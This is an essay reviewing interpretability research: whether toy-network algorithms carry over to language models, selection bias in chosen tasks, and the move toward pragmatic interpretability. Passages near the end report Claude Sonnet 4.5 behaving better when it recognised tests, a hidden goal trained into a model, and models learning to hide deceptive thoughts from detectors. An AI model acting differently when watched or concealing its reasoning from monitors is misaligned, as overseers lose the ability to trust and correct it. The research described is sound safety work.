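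The accounts disagree about some details. Claude has features for numbers that begin with a particular digit, such as 9. These features switch on and off abruptly, which a few smooth waves can't reproduce. The accounts also differ on how far the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of unrelated rules, whereas in the Clock the neurons for each period must jointly produce the right angle. Removing neurons does not settle this, because a neuron that helps to form a wave of period 5 would also matter most for certain remainders after division by 5. The same problem arose with permutations, where the ablations fitted both the matrix account and the coset account.

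All three accounts also need an intermediate step between reading the two numbers and representing their sum. According to the Anthropic team, this is because a neuron that adds up its inputs and switches on when the total is positive cannot respond only to pairs that sum to 5. If it responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Claude avoids this problem by using features that act like entries in an addition table, such as the one for 6 and 9.

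### Six months after August

Calendar questions provide a clearer test, because the toy results suggest a specific procedure. Language models represent the months as points on a circle, so a model could find the month six months after August by rotating halfway round it, as the Clock does. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) calls this a natural hypothesis but shows that Llama-3.1-8B instead treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February.

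They showed this by copying activity between prompts. When they copied the part that carries the answer from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying in the opposite direction made it answer 14. This worked in over 60% of cases, counting those in which the model gave an answer 100 too high, such as 114. The result is hard to reconcile with a 12-month circle, on which 2 and 14 are the same point.

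The method also explained some of Llama's mistakes. When Llama wrongly answered questions such as "twenty months after October", copying its activity into an ordinary sum still produced the correct total (30 in this example) 63% of the time. Llama had often added correctly but then failed to convert the total into a month.

Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months at the word "August", but based on the results from toy networks, we would expect it where the model combines the two numbers. The model does this in layer 18 at the end of the prompt, and at that position they could not reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25.

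Waves still mattered, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. The team traced much of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form one group for each period, and the outputs within a group add up to an arrow that points to the answer on that group's circle. This is more coordinated than a bag of rules, and closer to the Clock.

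The study also suggests where the missing multiplication might happen. Each neuron in Llama calculates two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them, which the neurons in the toy network could not do. On calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons used one sum to read the starting point and the other to read the number of steps, which would be a convenient way to multiply two waves. On ordinary addition, however, all 28 neurons mixed the two numbers in both weighted sums, so the evidence is weaker for the task that the Clock was meant to explain.

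The team could change the model's answer by shifting these waves, but only after making them ten times as strong, so other parts of the model may also represent the sum. The team studied only one model and does not assume that others work the same way.

### Waves that come from the text

A wave in a model's number representations is weak evidence that the model uses it. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found waves of period 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it checked and in older systems that only assign each word a list of numbers. It also found them in a simple count of how often each number appears in a body of text, presumably because people favour round numbers.

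They then trained several types of network on the same text and tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 for a transformer. It did no better than chance for an LSTM, an older type of network, even though the LSTM's wave of period 10 was stronger than the transformer's.

For example, suppose a network represents the numbers from 0 to 5 as 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21. The odd numbers are on average 1 higher than the even ones, which creates a wave of period 2, but no single cut-off separates odd from even. If the network instead represents them as 0, 1, 0.1, 1.1, 0.2 and 1.2, the wave is equally strong, but a cut-off at 0.5 separates odd from even. Fu and colleagues prove that a wave of the right period is necessary for this kind of separation but not sufficient.

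They cite Nanda and colleagues among those who inferred too much from such waves. The criticism is not entirely fair, because Nanda's team also removed and replaced the waves and measured the effect. The criticism is a good objection to studies that only look for peaks in a Fourier transform.

Fu and colleagues also found that ordinary addition can make modular arithmetic useful. They trained models from scratch on sums too long to fit into one symbol, so the models had to answer in blocks of three digits. Each block is a sum modulo 1,000, and the models developed circular representations. When every number fitted into one symbol, the outcome depended on the training method. Modular addition is therefore less artificial than it looks, at least for models that split up long numbers.

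Long sums also require carrying, which none of the three accounts of 36 + 59 includes as a separate step. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes work by Wen and colleagues on sums of around ten digits. Errors in these sums tend to be off by one, because noise pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits. A complete account of two-digit addition might therefore leave out something that matters for longer numbers.

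### Counting the characters in a line

Some hypotheses about numbers came from outside modular arithmetic. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to start a new line in text wrapped to a fixed width. The model receives chunks of text of different lengths rather than individual characters, so it has to add up those lengths and account for the width to break the line in the right place.

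Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the running count as a position along a curve that occupies only a few dimensions. Different features respond to different stretches of the curve. The team compares these features to place cells, neurons that respond when an animal is in a particular location. Attention heads then transform the curve in a way the team calls twisting.

Models often represent quantities as curves, but this curve is not a Clock. The team described it with concepts from geometry and neuroscience, so prior knowledge still shaped the explanation, though not knowledge of how toy networks add.

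### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. If a prompt lists several film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, a language model can often label the next one correctly.

In the toy version, each prompt contains pairs of numbers *x* and *y* related by *y* = *wx*, where *w* changes from prompt to prompt, and the network has to predict *y* for a new *x*. In the experiments, *x* is usually a list of numbers and *w* a list of weights. Estimating *w* is called linear regression, and textbooks describe several ways to do it. Researchers trained small transformers on many such prompts and asked which method the transformers had learned.

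One candidate was gradient descent, the method people use to train neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts *w* to reduce the error on the examples. Von Oswald and colleagues, in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), showed that a single attention layer can carry out one such step. With *N* examples, a starting value of *w* = 0 and a step size *η*, one step gives this prediction for a new input *x*:

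(*η*/*N*) × (*y*₁*x*₁*x* + *y*₂*x*₂*x* + … + *y*ₙ*x*ₙ*x*), where *n* = *N*.

An attention layer simplified by leaving out the softmax can compute exactly this. It multiplies the new input by each earlier one to get a weight, then adds up the *y* values, each multiplied by its weight. The softmax would normally make the weights positive and make them add up to 1.

Other teams proposed different methods. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek and colleagues compared trained transformers with gradient descent, ordinary least squares and ridge regression. Least squares calculates the best-fitting *w* directly, and ridge regression does the same with a penalty for large weights. They found that only small models behaved like gradient descent, while larger ones behaved more like least squares. Von Oswald and colleagues argued that larger models still use gradient descent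 but also transform the data. In 2023, Deqing Fu and colleagues proposed that transformers use a method resembling Newton's, which uses information about curvature to reach the answer in fewer steps.

### Why the textbook methods are hard to tell apart

Suppose the prompt gives two examples, *x* = 1 with *y* = 3 and *x* = 2 with *y* = 6, so the correct *w* is 3. Least squares divides the sum of *xy* (15) by the sum of *x*² (5) and gets 3 in one step. Ridge regression adds a penalty to the 5, so a penalty of 0.1 gives 15/5.1 ≈ 2.94.

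Gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 starts at *w* = 0 and halves the remaining error at every step. A Newton-like method instead approximates the ideal step size, which is 1/2.5 because the average of *x*² is 2.5. It starts with the guess *m* = 0.2 and repeatedly replaces *m* with 2*m* − 2.5*m*². Its estimate of *w* is 7.5*m*, since the average of *xy* is 7.5.

| Method | 1st estimate | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Eventually |
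|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.50 | 2.25 | 2.63 | 2.81 | 3.00 |
| Newton-like method | 1.50 | 2.25 | 2.81 | 2.99 | 3.00 |

Both methods end at the least-squares answer, so any network that has learned the task well will closely match all three. The methods also share intermediate values, since the third and fourth Newton-like estimates are the same as the fourth and eighth from gradient descent. A researcher who compares one layer of a network with gradient descent can therefore find a number of steps that fits, even if the network is doing something closer to Newton's method. Ridge regression can also match the result of an unfinished calculation. With a penalty of 5, it gives 15/10 = 1.5, the same as a single gradient step.

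Variants of gradient descent make the boundaries even less clear. According to the review *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues proved that the best possible transformer for this kind of task performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the step to suit the data. In the example, rescaling the step size to 0.4 gives 3.00 in one step, the same answer as least squares.

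The original results mostly showed that a network's predictions resembled those of a known method, but several known methods make similar predictions. Researchers can distinguish these methods by making the problem harder. With noisy examples, ridge regression and least squares give different answers. If some inputs vary much more than others, ordinary gradient descent becomes slow but Newton's method does not. Researchers can also compare how quickly the predictions improve from layer to layer.

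*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn et al., 2023) cautions that even if some weights would make a transformer perform an algorithm, training may not find them. It also notes that it is hard to define mathematically what it would mean for a transformer to learn gradient descent for functions in general.

### Do pretrained language models do this?

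Some researchers went further and claimed that ordinary language models learn from their prompts by an implicit form of gradient descent. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) distinguishes two claims that people had conflated. The first is that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent on a given task. The second is that the weights produced by training on ordinary text do so on any well-defined task. The toy results support only the first claim.

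They point out several differences between the toy networks and real models. Researchers trained the toy networks specifically on prompts made of examples, while language models learn from ordinary text. Von Oswald and colleagues' hand-built weights would require more than 99.99% of the entries in some of the model's weight matrices to be zero, but the matrices in LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, have far fewer near-zero weights. The hand-built weights also depend on the number of examples in the prompt, which varies in practice.

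Shen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B on four tasks, including sorting news stories by topic. They first gave the model up to eight examples in the prompt. Separately, they trained it on the same examples with gradient descent and tested it without examples in the prompt. The model was usually more accurate with examples in the prompt, and the words it ranked as most likely differed between the two methods. With gradient descent, its accuracy on news stories was 42% after training on eight examples and only 69% after training on 512.

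Changing the order of the examples in the prompt also changed the model's predictions substantially. Standard gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Two variants of gradient descent can depend on order, but reordering the examples changed their predictions less than it changed the model's.

This is good evidence against the claim that learning from a prompt is equivalent to training the whole model on the same examples. It is weaker evidence against the idea that some small part of the model carries out a few steps of gradient descent. To test that idea, Shen and colleagues trained one table of weights in a middle or deep layer, and the results still differed from learning in the prompt. But they had to guess which weights to train, because checking every possible part was not feasible.

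Later theoretical work partly answers the objection about order. In most language models, each position can draw only on earlier ones. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), transformers with this restriction can implement online gradient descent, which updates after each example, so its result can depend on the order of the examples. One analysis found that this version isn't guaranteed to reach the best answer. The online version makes the hypothesis more compatible with how language models behave, but the theoretical work doesn't show that they use it. The survey still describes the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question.

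Researchers continue to report matches between language models and textbook algorithms. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, consider prompts that contain a model's earlier answers and their scores. They prove that attention can combine these in a way that resembles REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for learning from rewards. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions. When they test how well it holds in real language models, they find that attention correlates strongly with the scores. This fits their theory, but a model that copied its best earlier answers would show the same correlation.

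### Representations carried over better than algorithms

The clearest finding to carry over from toy networks to language models is that they represent numbers as waves. Changing those waves inside the models changes their answers, so the waves help produce the answers and don't just reflect patterns in the text. The Clock as a whole has carried over less well. In Llama, groups of neurons combine waves to produce a sum, much as the Clock would, but nobody has isolated the trigonometric step in ordinary addition, and the model does not rotate around a circle of months. For in-context learning, the toy networks have shown what transformers can do, but not which algorithm, if any, pretrained models use.

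Prior knowledge of the toy results helped most when it led to a prediction that could fail. Because Feucht and colleagues knew what a 12-month Clock should do, they could show that Llama does something else. Prior knowledge narrowed the search when researchers treated a resemblance to a known algorithm as a match, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with the helix for the sum. Gradient descent was similarly appealing because it was the learning algorithm everyone in the field already knew. To test properly whether language models use it, researchers would have to find the quantity a model is supposed to be updating, the equivalent of *w*, and change it directly.

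## What do successes on selected tasks predict about frontier models?

Successfully reverse-engineering a small network could support the modest conclusion that people can understand some trained networks, or the bolder one that they can understand most of them. AI safety researchers mainly want to know whether people can understand a particular frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, well enough to rely on what they find.

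Selection bias could undermine the claim about most networks, but not the more modest claim. A claim about a particular frontier model also depends on how closely that model resembles the networks researchers have studied.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

Political scientists had the same problem when they tried to explain why some poor countries grew rich. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, describes how scholars often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown fast. All five governments had tightly controlled workers, so many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow.

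Geddes scored labor repression in developing countries from 1, where unions were free, to 4, where they were illegal or completely under government control, and compared the scores with economic growth between 1960 and 1982. Repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth among seven East Asian countries, but only 7% across the developing world, where more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

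The East Asian figure is misleading even though regional specialists did not pick those countries for their growth. Growth in the region was unusually high, so choosing by region had much the same effect as choosing by growth. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they choose tasks with short, exact rules. If such tasks are easier to explain than most, the sample is skewed even when researchers don't know in advance that an analysis will succeed.

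Looking only at successes also makes it hard to say what caused them. The best-known case studies all use mathematics that already existed. To find out whether this is why people could understand the networks, someone would also have to look at networks that people have failed to understand, where familiar mathematics might be just as common. For example, ARC has not managed to explain a 432-weight network whose task requires only comparing numbers.

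Geddes says only that nobody can assume a pattern in a selected sample holds more widely, not that the pattern is always false. How biased a sample is also depends on what it is supposed to represent. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a later article on selection bias in qualitative research, treats this choice of comparison as crucial. The published networks may be a reasonable sample of small networks trained on group operations, but they are a very poor sample of the networks people use.

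### What a success is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much selection can weaken the evidence. In this example, a task is clean if a network trained on it develops a mechanism that people can describe briefly. A pessimist thinks 5% of tasks are clean, and an optimist thinks 50% are. Researchers can partly tell which tasks are clean, so they study 40% of the clean tasks and 1% of the others. Of the tasks they study, they succeed on 90% of the clean ones and 5% of the rest.

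If there are 10,000 possible tasks, the pessimist and the optimist expect the following results.

| | Pessimist (5% clean) | Optimist (50% clean) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks studied | 200 | 2,000 |
| Other tasks studied | 95 | 50 |
| Successes | About 185 | About 1,800 |
| Success rate | 63% | 88% |

The pessimist thinks only one task in 20 is clean but still expects researchers to succeed on 63% of the tasks they choose, while the optimist expects 88%. A success on a chosen task therefore favours the optimist's view by only about 1.4 to 1. On a randomly drawn task, the optimist would expect success 47.5% of the time and the pessimist 9.25%, so a success would favour the optimist's view by 5.1 to 1. A reader who began undecided between the two views would become 58% confident in the optimist's after a success on a chosen task, and 84% confident after a success on a random one. Ten successes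 on chosen tasks provide about as much evidence as two on random tasks.

A failure is more informative on a chosen task than on a random one. The optimist thinks nearly all the tasks researchers choose are clean, and so expects researchers to fail on only 12% of them. The pessimist expects researchers to fail on 37%, because clean tasks are so rare that researchers often choose other tasks by mistake. A failure on a chosen task therefore favours the pessimist by 3.1 to 1. On a random task the ratio would be only 1.7 to 1, because even the optimist expects failure on about half of those.

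The failure on the 432-weight network may favour the pessimist by less than 3.1 to 1, even though finding the second-largest number in a list seems easy. That ratio assumes that researchers nearly always succeed on clean tasks, but ARC uses a much stricter standard of success than most. If researchers met ARC's standard on only half of the clean tasks they studied, a failure would favour the pessimist by just 1.3 to 1.

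The evidence changes again if researchers keep most of their failures to themselves.

| How the result reached the reader | A success favours the optimist by | A failure favours the pessimist by |
|---|---|---|
| Random task, every result published | 5.1 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Chosen task, every result published | 1.4 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |
| Chosen task, one failure in ten published | 1.05 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 |

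When researchers publish only one failure in ten, a published success barely helps the reader decide between the optimist and the pessimist, because both expect at least 94% of published results to be successes. If researchers published no failures, another success would not favour either side unless the reader knew how many attempts the researchers had made.

These numbers depend on untested assumptions, especially about how well researchers can recognise a clean task before they start. If they could not recognise one at all, they would in effect be choosing tasks at random. The calculation also treats each attempt as independent, but papers on the same task are not, so a tenth paper on modular addition should count for much less than a first paper on a new task.

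### From model organisms to frontier models

Results from even a fair sample of toy tasks might not apply to frontier models. Biologists face the same problem when they use mice to study human disease. *Across the Boundaries* (Steel, 2008) examines how scientists carry causal conclusions from one setting to another, such as from animals to humans. One difficulty is called the extrapolator's circle. Scientists need to know how a process works in humans to judge whether mice are a good guide to it, but if they already knew that, they would not need to study the mice.

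Steel's solution is to compare the two mechanisms only at the stages where they are most likely to differ. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott relates Steel's book to language models and suggests that many problems in studying them concern the limits of extrapolation. Interpretability researchers can make Steel's comparison more easily than biologists, because they can record and change any number inside a language model whose weights they have. In the calendar experiments on Llama, for example, the model represented months on a circle, as the toy results suggested, but did not add by rotating around it.

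The analysis of frontier models is most likely to differ at the stages that rely on knowing every correct answer or testing every input. Frontier models are built for tasks that have no exact target function. Nobody can list the correct replies to a request for advice, for example, so an analyst can't check an explanation against every right answer, as researchers did for addition modulo 59. An analyst also can't test every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten symbols.

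Frontier models also do many tasks with the same weights. When researchers removed a frequency from the modular addition network, they could assume that any damage was to addition, because the network did nothing else. In a language model, the weights used for addition may also help with French grammar or chess. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, mentions another problem called self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for a part that researchers disable, so an important part can look unimportant.

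Much of what frontier models learn also can't be derived from a rule. A short formula generates the whole table for addition modulo 113, but a model has to store the location of each famous building separately. A complete explanation of the model would have to include these stored facts.

Researchers have already misread what an experiment on stored facts showed. In a case Nanda described to the podcaster Rob Wiblin, researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, so they seemed to have replaced the stored fact. But when later prompts mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered Rome. The edit had apparently added a much stronger fact that overrode the old one.

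Models that work as agents add another difficulty. The toy networks produced a single answer, but agents produce long chains of reasoning, use software and respond to the results, so the behaviour an analyst wants to explain may extend over thousands of steps.

Toy networks and frontier models are both trained by gradient descent, and many are transformers. These similarities make it reasonable to take hypotheses from toy networks, as researchers did when they looked for waves in language models. They are a weak reason to expect a complete explanation of a frontier model, because the two kinds of network differ in the properties that made complete explanations possible in toy networks.

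### A method that worked on a small model

Sparse autoencoders provide a test of how well a success carries over to frontier models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single concept. In 2023 the method produced many readable features from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons.

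Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes how the optimism faded over the next two years. Features turned out to be less specific than their labels suggested. One that seemed to mean "God" might respond to anything awe-inspiring, or to text with no obvious connection to religion. Different teams also extracted different features from the same model.

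Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and reports that the method still worked, in a technical sense, on frontier models. The team had predicted that classifiers built from the features the autoencoders found would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly false. The features were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a signal for whether a model has any information about a named person.

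The readable features in the small model were therefore a poor guide to how useful the method would be. This fits Casper's view that success on simple problems is weak evidence about hard ones. But this is only one method, and researchers may have learned from it what to try next. Even a sceptic in the older debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, who argued that existing work explained too little of models' performance to be near success, said it is hard to be confident that a new field won't work.

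### Giving up on complete explanations

Nanda now leads the Google DeepMind team and has lowered his own expectations. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, he thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". He had gone from seeing a low chance of something incredibly important to seeing a high chance of something moderately important. That December, his team announced that complete reverse-engineering was no longer its main goal.

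*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for choosing projects by whether they help with a concrete safety problem. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which are problems on current models that stand in for ones expected in later models. Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but largely because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

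The researchers didn't need to understand how Claude worked as a whole to do this. They found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts. But Google DeepMind's team notes that the direction could have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the problem it seemed to reveal, though the team doubts that this happened.

The team says it changed direction because it was disappointed by progress on complete explanations, including its own, and wanted work that would pay off within about ten years. Models had also begun to show behaviour that researchers could previously only speculate about. The team now considers toy models, and even GPT-2 small, so different from frontier models that people could easily end up studying quirks that will not generalise. It still sees a place for projects on these models but holds them to a higher standard.

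It also attributes the field's successes to researchers concentrating on the legible part of each network. On this view, some legible structure accounts for the main features of a network's behaviour, but a long tail of messy rules also affects performance. If so, researchers select within each network as well as between tasks, and they could correctly explain part of every behaviour they examined without completely explaining any of them.

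Choosing problems for their importance should reduce the bias towards easy tasks. Proxy tasks can also test whether analysts find something they did not choose. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers tried to discover it without being told what it was. But the team notes that some solutions consisted of searching the training data for suspicious documents, which may not work on a real case.

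The pragmatic approach could also introduce a new selection problem. The team recommends dropping an exploratory project that shows no promise after a short period, often two weeks. That may be a sensible use of time, but outsiders will never hear about many of the failures unless researchers record them.

### The case for continuing

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI and took part in the work on sparse models, defends the original goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that it would help most when several explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model might be scheming. He also argues that full understanding is more likely to remain useful for future AI systems very different from current ones, because a method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning.

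He thinks the field can measure its progress. One test replaces a model's activations with values calculated from written explanations and checks whether the model still performs well. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests he knows of, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He sees room for improvement and cites the sparse circuits as evidence of progress. The published circuit for identifying indirect objects consists of whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, whereas sparse models can perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

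However, he also writes that neurons picked at random from the sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team isolated. This is direct evidence of selection within a network, and it comes from someone defending the ambitious approach. The simple circuits show that some behaviours in these models have simple explanations, but not that the rest of the model is equally simple.

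He proposes working up to larger models by fully interpreting something like GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and using what researchers learn to interpret GPT-2. This could work if the same patterns recur as models grow, but it would be less promising if much of the difficulty comes from knowledge and skills that appear only in larger models. He concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

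One commenter objected that no person could fully understand a model, because it contains more detail about the world than anyone could hold in mind. Looking up only the details needed to answer one question does not avoid the problem, because the analyst still has to rule out relevant structure elsewhere in the model. If the goal is just to be more confident than before, the commenter saw little difference between the ambitious and pragmatic approaches.

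Another commenter thought the difference would matter once people trained models against the results. If developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds deceptive thoughts, the model may learn to hide them from the detector. Someone who understands what causes the deceptive thoughts might be able to fix the cause instead. This is a reason to want complete explanations, but it is not evidence that researchers can obtain them.

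ARC agrees that complete explanations are worth pursuing but thinks the field should have tried to fully understand slightly complex models instead of partially understanding enormously complex ones. It argues that if people ever fully understand a model with billions of weights, they will probably first reach the point where understanding one with a few hundred is easy. Frontier models can also do the tasks in AlgZoo, so a complete explanation of such a model would have to cover those abilities.

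This way of using toy networks is the least affected by selection bias, because it treats failure on a small network as a warning about larger ones but doesn't assume that success will carry over. But larger networks may not always be harder to understand. The 432-weight network has fewer neurons than ARC's hand-built version, so it may have to use each one for several purposes. A language model has far more neurons and might find the second-largest number in a way that is easier to follow. Researchers may therefore not need to fully understand the small network to understand how a larger one does the same task.

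### Most neurons seem to have one main job

Several findings from late 2026 depend much less on hand-picked tasks, because researchers started from neurons in ordinary language models without a known solution to look for. For years most of the field had thought individual neurons were nearly impossible to interpret. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron.

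In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that people had misread the evidence that single neurons respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who helped find the circuits that made the idea popular, now thinks this neuron detects V-shapes. Other neurons have several uses that grew out of one another during training. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

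Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a separate pole.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and people do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, GPT-2 XL.

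The two percentages come from different models and measures, so thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* against reading them as a like-for-like improvement. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison. Cammarata recently examined a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, with help from modern AI tools, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. Because the sample was random, Cammarata could not choose convenient neurons.

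Analysts can still choose what counts as one job, because almost any collection of images has something in common if described loosely enough. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on how closely related two uses must be and on whether the analyst includes weak activations. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Nanda found the definition too loose and thought several examples still had unrelated meanings.

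A good description should therefore predict something new. The V-shape account does this to some extent, since the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Cammarata and others at the company Goodfire, tested descriptions more systematically on the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron under study, and the team checked what could be done with it:

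- **Prediction.** A second AI model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The team removed a neuron and put back activations guessed from its description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that they considered repairable.
- **New examples.** Agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, the short chunks of text that models read.

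The new examples are strong evidence that the descriptions capture something real. The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. The description "geography" would distinguish passages about Colorado from most other text, even if the neuron responded only to Colorado.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what a neuron adds to a model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs alone seem to cover two unrelated subjects, and an automatic description of them didn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

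They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent related concepts. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable. This makes understanding stored facts look less hopeless, though it does not reduce the number of facts.

These studies weaken the claim that familiar structure exists only where researchers have arranged for it. However, they only address what a model represents, whereas reverse-engineering also has to explain how the model computes with those representations. A readable neuron is evidence about which concepts a model represents, just as the waves in a toy network are evidence about how it represents numbers.

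### Do understandable parts make an understood algorithm?

People can correctly label the parts of a network without knowing how those parts work together to carry out an algorithm. Teams studying permutations found real patterns in the neurons but disagreed about the algorithm the networks used. In Llama, a list of what each arithmetic neuron responds to would not have shown that groups of them together indicate an answer's position on a circle.

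Nanda worries that the list can also leave out what matters most. In the Hindustan Times report, he gives the deliberately absurd example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with something representing socks. Accurate descriptions of each would not mention the plan, so researchers would have to examine combinations, which far outnumber neurons.

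Larger models also contain more to explain. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the parts of the network they tested, and the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. This suggests that an analyst can ignore most neurons on any given token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then applied the same limit on loss to 23 models of different sizes. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore be easier to read neuron by neuron but still take much longer to explain.

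Cammarata expects the opposite effect to be stronger. In passages that thezvi quotes, he compares the work to a crossword, in which each answer makes the others easier, and suggests that understanding a whole network might be easier than understanding only the parts people care about. AI agents can also do much of the labelling now, so having many neurons to label is less of an obstacle than it was. But Cammarata calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative".

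One way to find out would be to apply the test Leo Gao describes to many neurons at once. The 73% figure for simulation concerns neurons removed one at a time. If researchers replaced thousands at once with values calculated from their descriptions, small errors might cancel out, or they might build up from layer to layer until the model stopped working. If the model still performed well, that would be much stronger evidence that the descriptions contain the algorithm, though someone would still have to work out from them what the algorithm was.

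In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues leave the larger question open. They describe a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, which may widen as models grow. They also say it is unclear whether current methods are adequate for the serious failures that behavioural testing would miss. They list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk. Plausible labels for nearly every neuron in a model could easily encourage such confidence.
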